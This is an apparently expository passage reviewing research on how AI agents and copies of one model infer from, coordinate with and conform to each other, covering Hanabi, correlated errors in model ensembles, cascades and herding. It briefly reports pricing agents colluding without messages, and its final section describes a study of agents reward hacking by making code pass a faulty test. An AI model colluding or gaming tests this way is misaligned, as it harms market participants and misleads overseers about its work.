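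Language models play Hanabi without having trained together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, each made up of separate instances of the same model. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored over 13 points, and the others less than 10. When given strategy advice and lists of the cards each player might hold, the best models averaged 15 to 18. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score over 23.

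The models had difficulty keeping track of what each player knew. When four of the best had to make their own notes instead of receiving the lists, their average scores fell by between 1.2 and 3.7 points. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how well current models play.

Ramesh and colleagues also put one instance of Grok-3-mini into teams of o4-mini. Teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The mixed teams may have avoided a collapse in score because these models had no private conventions from joint training that could clash. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models.

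In *LLM-Hanabi*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked how far success depends on interpreting hints correctly. Whenever a model gave a hint in their five-player games, it stated its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient then gave its own interpretation, and another language model judged how well these statements matched. Across 14 models, game scores correlated at 0.76 with how well recipients understood the reasons for hints, and at 0.58 with how well the hinting models predicted the recipients' interpretations.

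Understanding a partner may therefore matter more than predicting how the partner will understand you, but more capable models could just be better at everything. A model's stated reason may also differ from what led to its choice. Even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 30 points out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. With Ramesh and colleagues' prompts, the same model averaged 14.2 out of 25 in two-player games, so scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the game.

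### Do agents form models of their partners without special training?

SAD has no explicit public belief, but its agents learn to respond to what their partners' actions imply. They might represent what their partners know or intend, or learn useful responses without representing either.

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) presents a game in which agents benefit from tracking what others know. Three or four agents move around a grid exchanging pieces of information, and they earn rewards for hearing or passing on something new. They can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours, so they have to infer what others have told each other out of earshot.

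Some agents had a general-purpose recurrent memory, while others used one of three built-in methods for keeping a table of who knew what. The best table method beat the general-purpose memory in 10 of the 12 versions of the game, tied in one and lost in one. Over all 12, it earned 42% more on average. Picking the best method separately for each version makes the advantage look somewhat larger than it is. In one version with four agents, the average reward was 30 with the general-purpose memory, 40 with the best table method, and 70 for agents that received a correct table of everyone's knowledge.

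Sclar and colleagues also designed tests of whether agents could reason about each other's knowledge. In one test, an agent had to anticipate where another would go next. Agents passed 69–76% of the time, but those without memory passed 74% of the time, so success on this test is not good evidence that an agent keeps track of what others know.

Rewards and test scores show only what agents do. To find out what a network represents, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applied this method to two agents that had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. Neither agent knew the other's goal. At the start, the probe was no better than chance at predicting which corridor an agent's partner would take, scoring 0.34 out of 1.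 By the fifth step, it scored 0.90.

But by then the partner's position may have revealed its corridor, so the network might have represented only where the partner was. The researcher also tried to change the agent's apparent belief by adding the probe's pattern for a particular corridor to the network's internal activity. This slightly changed the agent's next move but not its overall route. A network can contain information about a partner's goal without using it in the form that a probe detects.

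Both agents in this experiment also used the same network. The researcher warns that the probe may therefore have detected an effect of the shared network instead of an inference from the partner's movements, and plans to train the agents separately.

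## What changes when the agents are copies of one mind?

The two agents in the last experiment used the same network, so each was a *copy* of the other, an agent with the same policy but possibly different information. Instances of one language model are copies in this sense. A company can run thousands of them at once from the same *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network. Each instance has its own *context*, everything it has seen and done so far.

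Raileanu and colleagues' game-playing agents interpreted a partner's moves by assuming that the partner was just like them. That assumption, only a first approximation in their case, is exactly right when the agents are copies.

### Working back from a copy's action

Write *x* for a context and π(a|x) for the probability that the shared policy takes action *a* in that context. An observer who sees her copy take action *a* can apply Bayes' rule to the contexts it might have:

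P(x|a) ∝ π(a|x) × P(x)

The observer doesn't have to estimate π, because it is her own policy. A program can start a fresh instance of itself, give it each possible context in turn and record what it does. The observer still doesn't know how likely each context was beforehand, or how any random part of the copy's choice turned out.

Suppose Ann and Carol are copies at the betting table. Carol has seen a test come out red, which puts her probability at 0.70, and she then sees Ann's bet. What she learns from the bet depends on whether Ann saw the result of the same test.

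| What Carol knows about Ann's test | Carol's belief in red if Ann bets on red | Carol's belief in red if Ann bets on blue |
|---|---|---|
| It was the same test | 0.70 | Cannot happen |
| It was a separate test | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Each is equally likely | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If Ann saw the same test result as Carol, Carol could already predict Ann's bet and learns nothing from it. If Ann ran a separate test, Carol can infer its result from the bet. When Carol isn't sure which happened, a bet that agrees with her own result is weak evidence, because Ann may have seen that same result. A blue bet disagrees with Carol's result, which proves that Ann ran a separate test, so it is as strong as evidence as it would be if Carol had known this from the start.

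Random errors make a bet weaker evidence of what a copy saw. If both copies accidentally bet on the wrong colour 10% of the time, Ann might bet on blue even after seeing the same red result. In the last row of the table, a blue bet would then leave Carol's probability at 0.57 instead of 0.50.

Copies can be good at inferring what each other saw but still fail to correct each other's mistakes, because they interpret evidence the same way. Suppose their shared policy treats a smudged test strip as a sign of a red box, when smudges are more common with blue boxes. Carol correctly infers from Ann's bet that Ann saw a smudge, but she can't infer whether their shared interpretation is correct, so she makes the same mistake about what the smudge means.

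Copies also don't automatically know what the others have worked out. If two copies spend an hour on separate puzzles, each could solve the other's puzzle, but only by working through it itself.

### Having a policy and knowing it

An agent can follow its policy without being able to describe it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how language models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as tests of whether they gave in to pushback, and asked the models to predict how often they would show each behaviour. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Models that saw the items but answered about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

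Training can improve self-prediction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test that Binder and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a model has to predict its own outputs better than another model with the same information can. Models they had trained for the task passed. A review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a rival explanation, that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves. Which explanation is right hardly matters for inference between copies, since a copy is as similar as a model can get. But an untrained model that only asks itself what its copy would do may get a poor answer, and would do better to run the copy and observe its output.

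Models don't usually regard a copy as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. After the researchers trained the models on statements that "I" refers to the weights, 70% were. However, a model could deny that a copy is itself and still expect it to act the same way.

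### Do copies have a common prior?

Aumann's agreement theorem requires a common prior, which copies seem ideally suited to have. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, accepts that two instances of one model come about as close to a common prior as non-Bayesian systems can, because the same weights give the same probabilities for every possible answer to a given prompt. Two different models don't share a prior even if they learned from the same text, because their weights, which play the role of the prior, differ.

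A prior has to be consistent. Someone who gives rain a probability of 70% must give dry weather 30%, however the question is worded. Language models can contradict themselves when the wording changes, so two copies that read the same facts in different words may behave as if they had started from different priors.

Konigsberg also considers copies that receive the same prompt and give different answers. He calls this *pseudo-disagreement*, because the answers differ only through random sampling and not because either copy has evidence the other lacks. He claims more broadly that Aumann's theorem can't apply to language models at all, because they have no beliefs. A model's output is sampled from a probability distribution over pieces of text, not over states of the world.

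Inferring what an agent has seen from its actions requires fewer assumptions than Aumann's theorem does. If a model would advise selling a share after reading a bad report and keeping it after reading a good one, its advice reveals which report it read, whether or not the model has beliefs. The argument about missing evidence also doesn't apply to copies that have read different files or run different searches, because they have private information in the ordinary sense, and a disagreement between them can reveal it.

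Even answers to the same prompt can be worth comparing. If a model sometimes makes a calculation error, its most common answer over several attempts will be more reliable than its answer from any one attempt. This helps more when more of the model's error is random.

### How many opinions are a hundred copies worth?

Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

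σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of *n* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies groups of related models, credits this formula to Kish (1965). With ρ = 0.5, 100 copies are equivalent to 100/50.5 = 1.98 independent agents. Adding more copies can never raise this number above 1/ρ.

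| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation ρ between the copies' errors depends on how much of each error is shared. If each error is the sum of a shared part with variance *B* and a separate part with variance *V*, then ρ = B/(B + V). Copies that each collect their own evidence might have a shared bias with a variance of 1 and separate errors with a variance of 9, which gives ρ = 0.1. If they all read the same documents, any errors in those documents become shared, and ρ rises. Different evidence therefore makes copies more useful to each other, but no amount of it removes the bias in their common policy.

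*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how many independent estimates a set of model answers is worth, using Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. For a typical model of the 15 tested, 30 answers to the same question were worth about 1.08 independent estimates, which implies a correlation of about 0.92 between their errors. The random variation between a model's answers was independent, but it was small compared with the error shared by all its answers to a question. Taking the 30 answers from different models helped only a little, because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, which made the answers worth 1.65 independent estimates.

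Larger differences between models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 1.96. On two of three test sets, the best single judge clearly beat the whole panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

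Models also tend to pick the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

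With independent voters who are each right more often than not, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. With correlated voters, some risk of error always remains. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for it, using a model in which each voter errs when a normally distributed score falls below some cut-off, and any two voters' scores have correlation ρ. If each voter is right with probability α, the chance that an endless committee is wrong is

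Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For voters who are right 70% of the time and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 23%. One voter alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the whole committee removes less than a quarter of the errors.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive a similar floor. They then used 174,384 votes by 28 language models to predict how well committees would do on new cases. Predictions that allowed for shared errors had an R² of 0.967 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.840 for predictions that treated the votes as independent.

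A simple vote also gives groups of near-copies too much influence. If five instances of one model disagree with four unrelated models, the instances win five to four, although together they may provide little more evidence than one vote. *Hidden Clones* proposes that each family of related models first vote among themselves and then cast a single vote. This can help if families differ in size and each is usually right, but it discards some of the information within larger families.

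### Why the first to decide may be the least reliable

Correlated evidence also changes what an observer can learn from the timing of decisions. In Karamched and colleagues' models, each person gathered independent evidence and acted on reaching a set level of confidence, so the first person to act was as likely to be right as that confidence implied. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first to act are less accurate when some of the evidence is shared.

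In one model, every agent makes one observation at each step. With probability *c* they all see the same thing, and otherwise each makes its own observation. The agents don't watch each other, and each decides when its log odds reach θ or −θ. An agent picked at random before the start will be right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), whatever the value of *c*. But if *c* is between 0 and 1, the first agent to decide is less likely to be right than that.

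An agent's indecision can be evidence against a decision another agent has made. Suppose Ann decides on red, partly because of evidence Bob has also seen, and Bob hasn't decided. If red were right, Bob's private observations would probably have agreed with the shared evidence, and he might well have decided by now. His hesitation suggests that his private observations contradict the shared evidence, and so that the shared evidence was misleading.

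For two people with θ = 2, Stickler and colleagues give the exact correction. Each observation points to the truth with probability *p* ≈ 0.73 and away from it with probability *q* ≈ 0.27. Being first changes the log odds that the decision is right by

ln [ (c² + 2c(1 − c)(1 + q) + (1 − c)²(1 + 2pq)) / (c² + 2c(1 − c)(1 + p) + (1 − c)²(1 + 2pq)) ]

The numerator and denominator differ only in the middle term, which covers the cases where each person had one shared observation and one of their own. If half the observations are shared, the correction is −0.17. The first person to decide is then right 86% of the time, compared with 88% for someone alone.

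The effect is strongest when about half the evidence is shared. If none is shared, nothing about Ann's evidence can be inferred from the others' hesitation, and if all of it is shared, everyone decides at the same moment. The accuracy gap between the first and last decisions also widens as the group grows, and the first can be as much as 20% less accurate. Taking the majority view of the early deciders helps only a little, because the same misleading evidence probably persuaded them all.

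If several copies of a model read overlapping documents and each reports once its confidence is high enough, an observer may have good reason to give the later reports more weight. The copies are all equally confident, so only someone who sees the order in which they decided can make this correction.

### When many people consult the same AI

Shared evidence can also spread through people who are not copies of each other. Suppose people bet in turn, as in the basic cascade model. Some run their own 70% tests, while the rest ask the same AI, which gives them all the same answer. Everyone sees the bets, but not who asked the AI.

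If half the people ask the AI and it is also right 70% of the time, two red bets raise the public belief to 0.79. Two separate tests would raise it to 0.845, but here there is a one-in-four chance that both bettors repeated the same AI answer. People who understand this give the run of bets less weight and their own evidence more.

What happens next depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time. Ann bets on red, and the AI tells Bob that the box is blue. He knows that Ann didn't use the AI, or she would have bet on blue. Her bet must come from a test that is right 70% of the time, so he ignores the AI and copies her. AI users abandon the AI's answer so easily that their later bets don't reveal it, and others can't tell how much of a run of identical bets came from the AI. The more people use such an AI, the higher the risk of a wrong cascade.

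Now suppose the AI is right 98% of the time. Two people have bet on red, and the AI tells Carol that the box is blue. She knows that neither of them used the AI, so their bets reflect at most two separate tests. Together these are worth at most 1.69 in log odds, while the AI's answer is worth 3.89, so she bets on blue. Nobody with only a 70% test would have bet on blue after two bets on red, so her bet reveals the AI's answer to everyone, and they all follow it. The group is then wrong whenever the AI is wrong, which happens in 2% of cases.

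Between these extremes, a more accurate AI can sometimes make the group's final choice worse. Its answer may be strong enough for its users' choices to reveal it but too weak to determine what the group chooses. Small gains in accuracy can change who copies whom, so the chance of a wrong cascade can jump upwards at certain levels of accuracy.

### Why copies struggle to take different roles

Sometimes agents have to do different things, such as search different rooms. If two copies have the same context and choose without randomness, they will always pick the same room. Better reasoning doesn't help, because both copies will reason the same way and reach the same conclusion.

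*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about payoffs. Two copies that always make the same choice do as well as possible when rewarded for matching and as badly as possible when rewarded for differing. If the shared policy picks option *i* with probability pᵢ, two copies agree with probability Σpᵢ². A policy that picks the left-hand of two rooms 90% of the time sends both copies to the same room 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). Picking each room with equal probability reduces this to 50% with two rooms and 10% with ten.

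Copies that can see each other's choices can try again after a clash. Suppose two copies need to choose different rooms from a pair, and each tosses a coin to decide. If they toss again whenever they choose the same room, the chance that they still clash after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. This method requires no messages, but it fails if both copies get the same sequence of tosses.

A label that only one agent has works just as well. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested language models at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always gives its most likely answer. On one of its tasks, agents with identical descriptions succeeded 0.7% of the time. Calling one agent "A0" and the other "A1" raised this to 92.7%. "Leader" and "follower" also distinguish the agents by a single bit, but they worked slightly better, presumably because these words suggest who should do what.

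Language models are not good at producing randomness on their own. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), models that were given the odds of two options gave the more likely one every time. The researchers then let them roll an external die. In one experiment, 81 copies on a grid each held one of three roles and could see only their neighbours. Each copy could decide whether to roll and how to weight the outcomes. The number of conflicts sometimes rose but eventually fell to zero, and the copies stopped rolling.

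### Matching and differing without messages

Ballestero and colleagues compared copies of language models with people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second earned a reward for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third for giving a different one. Participants could not communicate. The researchers asked 16 models each question 50 times per condition, always in a fresh context, and recruited 301 people in the United States.

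The results show how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Condition | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies are much better than people at matching each other's answers, but mostly because they share habits. They already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to, and a reward for matching added only 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The models did still adjust their answers when they had to match, choosing the number 1 in 78.8% of cases, up from 5.8% when any number would do.

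When copies were rewarded for giving different answers, their written reasoning mostly discussed choosing something obscure. This is a sensible strategy, but copies that follow it may choose the same obscure answer. Models that reason at length before answering did better. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they were rewarded for matching.

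The models could have differed more often than they did. When told to list 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Lower temperatures made copies agree more in all three conditions. Higher temperatures seemed to make them agree less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even at the highest temperatures, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

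Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy, where the original instructions said only "another LLM". On average, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 points when they were rewarded for differing. Both changes are in the right direction, but neither is statistically significant. Models that don't reason at length did improve significantly at differing, perhaps because the reasoning models had already considered this possibility without the hint. The models often mentioned the copy in their reasoning, but most of them gained little from the information.

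### Games in which copies know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of games. They told each of 13 models that the other players ran the same model, and had the copies play about 53,000 single-round games without messages. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own. A score of 0 means the copies' joint result equalled that of the worst Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike, 1 is the best possible joint result, and −1 is the worst.

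Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. The other 11 models, which were smaller and open-weight, mostly did moderately well when the copies gained by doing the same thing. The games where the copies had to act differently were hardest, and several models scored below −0.5 in them. Model size made no consistent difference.

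In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent who is certain that its copy will choose as it does can ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ, and cooperate. This is the extreme case of Dawes's argument about one's own inclination, since one agent's choice reveals everyone's. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in this game. But Sinishaw and colleagues told every model about the copies, so the study can't show how much of the cooperation was due to that information.

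Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller models in games between two teams of two or three. The best models still scored above 0 in most kinds of game when there were two possible actions, but almost all scores fell below 0 when there were three actions. The researchers suggest that teams are harder because an agent with one partner has to match only one other reasoner, while an agent in a team must consider many ways the others might divide up.

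In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied what the models were told. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and is split equally between them. Each point contributed therefore returns only 0.8 points to the player who contributed it, but if both players contribute everything, each gets 16 points per round instead of the 10 they would get if neither contributed. A player who is sure that the other is a copy and will make the same choice should contribute everything.

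In the first two studies, some models were told they were playing against "another AI agent" and others that they were playing against themselves. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Telling models they were playing themselves changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Models told to put the common good first usually contributed less in this condition, and those told to be selfish usually contributed more.

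The effect was much smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons. When both players were instructed to be selfish, for example, GPT-4o's increase fell from 3.0 points to 0.1. In a third study, four real copies played each other. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to put the common good first, contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that it faced copies, whereas in the earlier studies it had contributed less when told this. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, the wording and the set-up, and it doesn't look like a consistent inference about what a copy would do.

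### Guessing a number together

In all these games, the copies could learn about each other only from the rules or, in the public goods game, from past contributions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which copies have to become different over time. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

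Identical agents can easily get stuck. Suppose ten copies must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 173. They all guess 20, and the total of 200 is too high. So they all guess 15 next, and the total of 150 is too low. As long as they all guess the same number, the total will be a multiple of ten, so it can never be 173. To reach the target, some copies must respond to the feedback differently from others.

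Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1. The groups often succeeded, but each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, which is consistent with randomness helping the copies avoid all making the same move.

Riedl then gave each agent in some groups of ten a different personality, and told the agents in some of these groups to think about what the others might do. The personalities made the agents differ in stable ways. With the added instruction, their guesses also began to complement each other, so that some made up for what others did. The agents became more like a team by Riedl's statistical measures, but neither change significantly raised the overall success rate.

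## What do language-model agents conclude from each other's actions?

Language models often change what they do after seeing what other agents have done. A model may have worked out what the others knew, or it may just be repeating a pattern in its context. Both can lead to the same action, so the action alone doesn't show which happened.

### Telling inference from imitation

Suppose Carol has run no test, but sees Ann bet on red and then bets on red herself. She may have inferred Ann's test result from the bet, or she may have copied the bet without forming any view about the box. An experimenter can tell which she did by keeping Ann's bet the same and changing something that would matter to Carol only if she were inferring Ann's result.

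| What the experimenter changes | If Carol infers | If Carol imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Carol now wins if her bet is wrong | She bets on blue | She bets on red |
| Carol knows that Ann's testing kit is broken | She ignores the bet | She bets on red |
| Carol sees ten red bets and knows that nine copied the first | She counts them as one bet | She follows them more readily than one bet |
| Carol runs her own 90% accurate test and it comes out blue | She bets on blue | She bets on red |

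Copies of a model can also act alike without inferring each other's beliefs or imitating each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents set prices for the same goods. The agents could not message each other, but they still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Each agent may have inferred that the others would keep prices high, copied the prices it saw, or settled on the same strategy independently.

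An observer can infer a belief only if the actor's behaviour reflects it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a single underlying belief from some of a model's answers and uses it to predict the rest, such as its decisions from the probabilities it states. This worked better for more capable models, which more consistently acted when their belief passed a fixed threshold, making their actions easier to interpret.

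In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models moving through grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their behaviour showed, so an observer who inferred their beliefs from their moves would underestimate what they knew.

### How much weight do models give to others' choices?

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapts the urn experiments used to study cascades in people. Nine models each received one private piece of evidence and the decisions of one to three advisers, then chose between two diagnoses, two legal outcomes or two kinds of investment. The instructions gave the accuracy of every source, and within each task the private evidence and the advisers were equally accurate.

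The researchers then estimated, on the log odds scale, how much weight the models gave each source. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, and a lower weight means the models updated too little on the evidence.

| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private evidence | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | about 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | about 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | about 0.71 |

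The models did more than follow the advisers. When one option had three more pieces of evidence in its favour than the other, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 65%, 89% or 93%, depending on the task. The models' average reported confidence was 68%, 86% and 87%, respectively. They were less confident in the legal task, where the sources were less accurate, which imitation alone would not explain.

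The study interprets the high weight on advisers in the legal task as a sign of something like social pressure, but the effect was small in absolute terms. Evidence that is 55% accurate shifts the log odds by only 0.20. If one adviser contradicts the private evidence, the correct probability is 0.50, and the estimated weights give 0.46. The accuracy and the subject also changed together, so the legal setting itself may have made the models more deferential. The models gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights.

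In the investment task, the models gave more weight to their own evidence, as people usually do in such experiments. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a similar tendency in repeats of classic experiments on herding among investors. The models relied mainly on private information rather than market trends, and Hansen and Lee consider these decisions more rational than people's. But ignoring others isn't always rational, as the cascade examples showed. When herding was the best choice, Hansen and Lee could get models to do it only by giving them explicit guidance about profit.

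The advisers were independent, so none of this shows how models would interpret a chain of bets in which later agents copy earlier ones. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents end up in a cascade once the public belief is strong enough. The proof assumes that the agents learn from each other by Bayes' rule, but the estimated weights suggest that this is only roughly true.

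### Learning a rule by watching

Models can also miss what others' behaviour reveals. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can work out a group's unstated rules from how its members behave and what they are punished for. The models' beliefs about the rules improved most after they had broken one themselves, less after they saw others break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

In one example, a model watched other agents make 173 permitted moves that contradicted its belief about a rule. It revised that belief only after it had itself broken the rule. People doing the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of watching and their own experience.

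*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) gave agents a set of options with different rewards, which they could explore alone or with information from their peers. Tests with simple programs that used no language model showed that the peers' information was useful. But two of the three language models tested did not do clearly better with it than without it when given the same amount of computing. The third, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward for each piece of text it generated when it had access to peers' information. The researchers ruled out the copying of poor options as the explanation.

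### Following a majority

Models respond much more strongly when they see what a majority has chosen. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. They gave each of 50 agents one of two letters at random. Agents then took turns looking at a list of everyone's current letter and choosing their own. Nobody told them to agree, and neither letter was better. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached complete agreement, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

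The researchers called the strength of this tendency the *majority force*. For most models, it weakened as the group grew, so each model had a maximum group size at which its agents could reliably agree. For the strongest models, this maximum was over 1,000 agents. Larger groups tended to split into factions.

The letters revealed no fact about the world for the agents to infer. Following the majority may still be a good way to coordinate, but this experiment can't show whether agents also follow majorities when they have reason to think the majority is wrong.

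Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia asked language models questions such as which of two lines matched a third in length. According to Dolan, models that were always right on their own began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. The models gave in more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". An agent that draws inferences from others' answers should also consider who gave them, but a judge has no special ability to compare lines, and the models had been given the picture.

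*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when they were uncertain and when more peers agreed. Qu and colleagues found that models were easier to mislead than to correct. Hussain and Nielbo tested ways of reducing conformity in 23 models and found that these methods generally also made the models less willing to accept correct answers from their peers.

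Agents can fail in this way even if they can talk. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

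### Music Lab

In most of these studies, the researchers decided what the majority appeared to think. When agents' own choices determine what later agents see, small early differences can grow. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this for people in 2006 with Music Lab, an online market for 48 unfamiliar songs. Participants were divided among nine separate "worlds", where they could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. In eight worlds, they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, and in the ninth they saw no counts.

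The download counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. A song that happened to get early downloads could become a hit in one world even if people who saw no counts didn't particularly like it. The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It chose four songs by their titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In the worlds with social influence, it also saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. The agents could not exchange messages.

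For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing counts. Another 5,760 saw counts beside songs in random order, and 5,760 saw the songs listed by popularity. Each of these two groups was divided into eight worlds. The total across the 13 models was 168,480 agents.

To measure how far the counts changed a world's choices, the researchers used

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in that world and qᵢ is its share among agents who saw no counts. The average was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order and about four times when they were listed by popularity.

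These ratios make the changes sound larger than they were, because D grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose there were only two songs, and each got half of the recommendations when nobody saw counts. If the split moved to 60–40, D would be 0.02. A move to 80–20 is three times as large a shift, but D would be 0.19, nearly ten times as high.

The models were also worse than people at correcting early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds that showed download counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The language models did not improve as consistently. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did. Each of the models' worlds had only 720 agents, so popularity might have moved closer to independent appeal if there had been more.

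More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its D was −0.85 when songs were listed by popularity and −0.55, just short of statistical significance, when they were listed in random order. In the popularity-ordered worlds, GPT-5's D was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high.

Choosing a popular title can be a sensible inference, since the agent hasn't read the lyrics yet and the count is some evidence about them. But the count leaves out everyone who read the song and didn't recommend it. If 100 agents read one song and 60 recommend it, while 20 read another and 16 recommend it, the first song has the higher count although a larger share of readers recommended the second. A careful agent would therefore give the counts only limited weight. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents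 mistook a higher count for a better-liked song or just imitated earlier choices.

The comparison with people is also inexact. Music Lab's participants listened to the songs, could sample as many as they liked, and downloaded songs rather than recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

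*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to separating inference from imitation, because several of its experiments kept a teammate's action the same and changed only the information about it. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and most ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

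Each agent received a programming problem with several tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that treated test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

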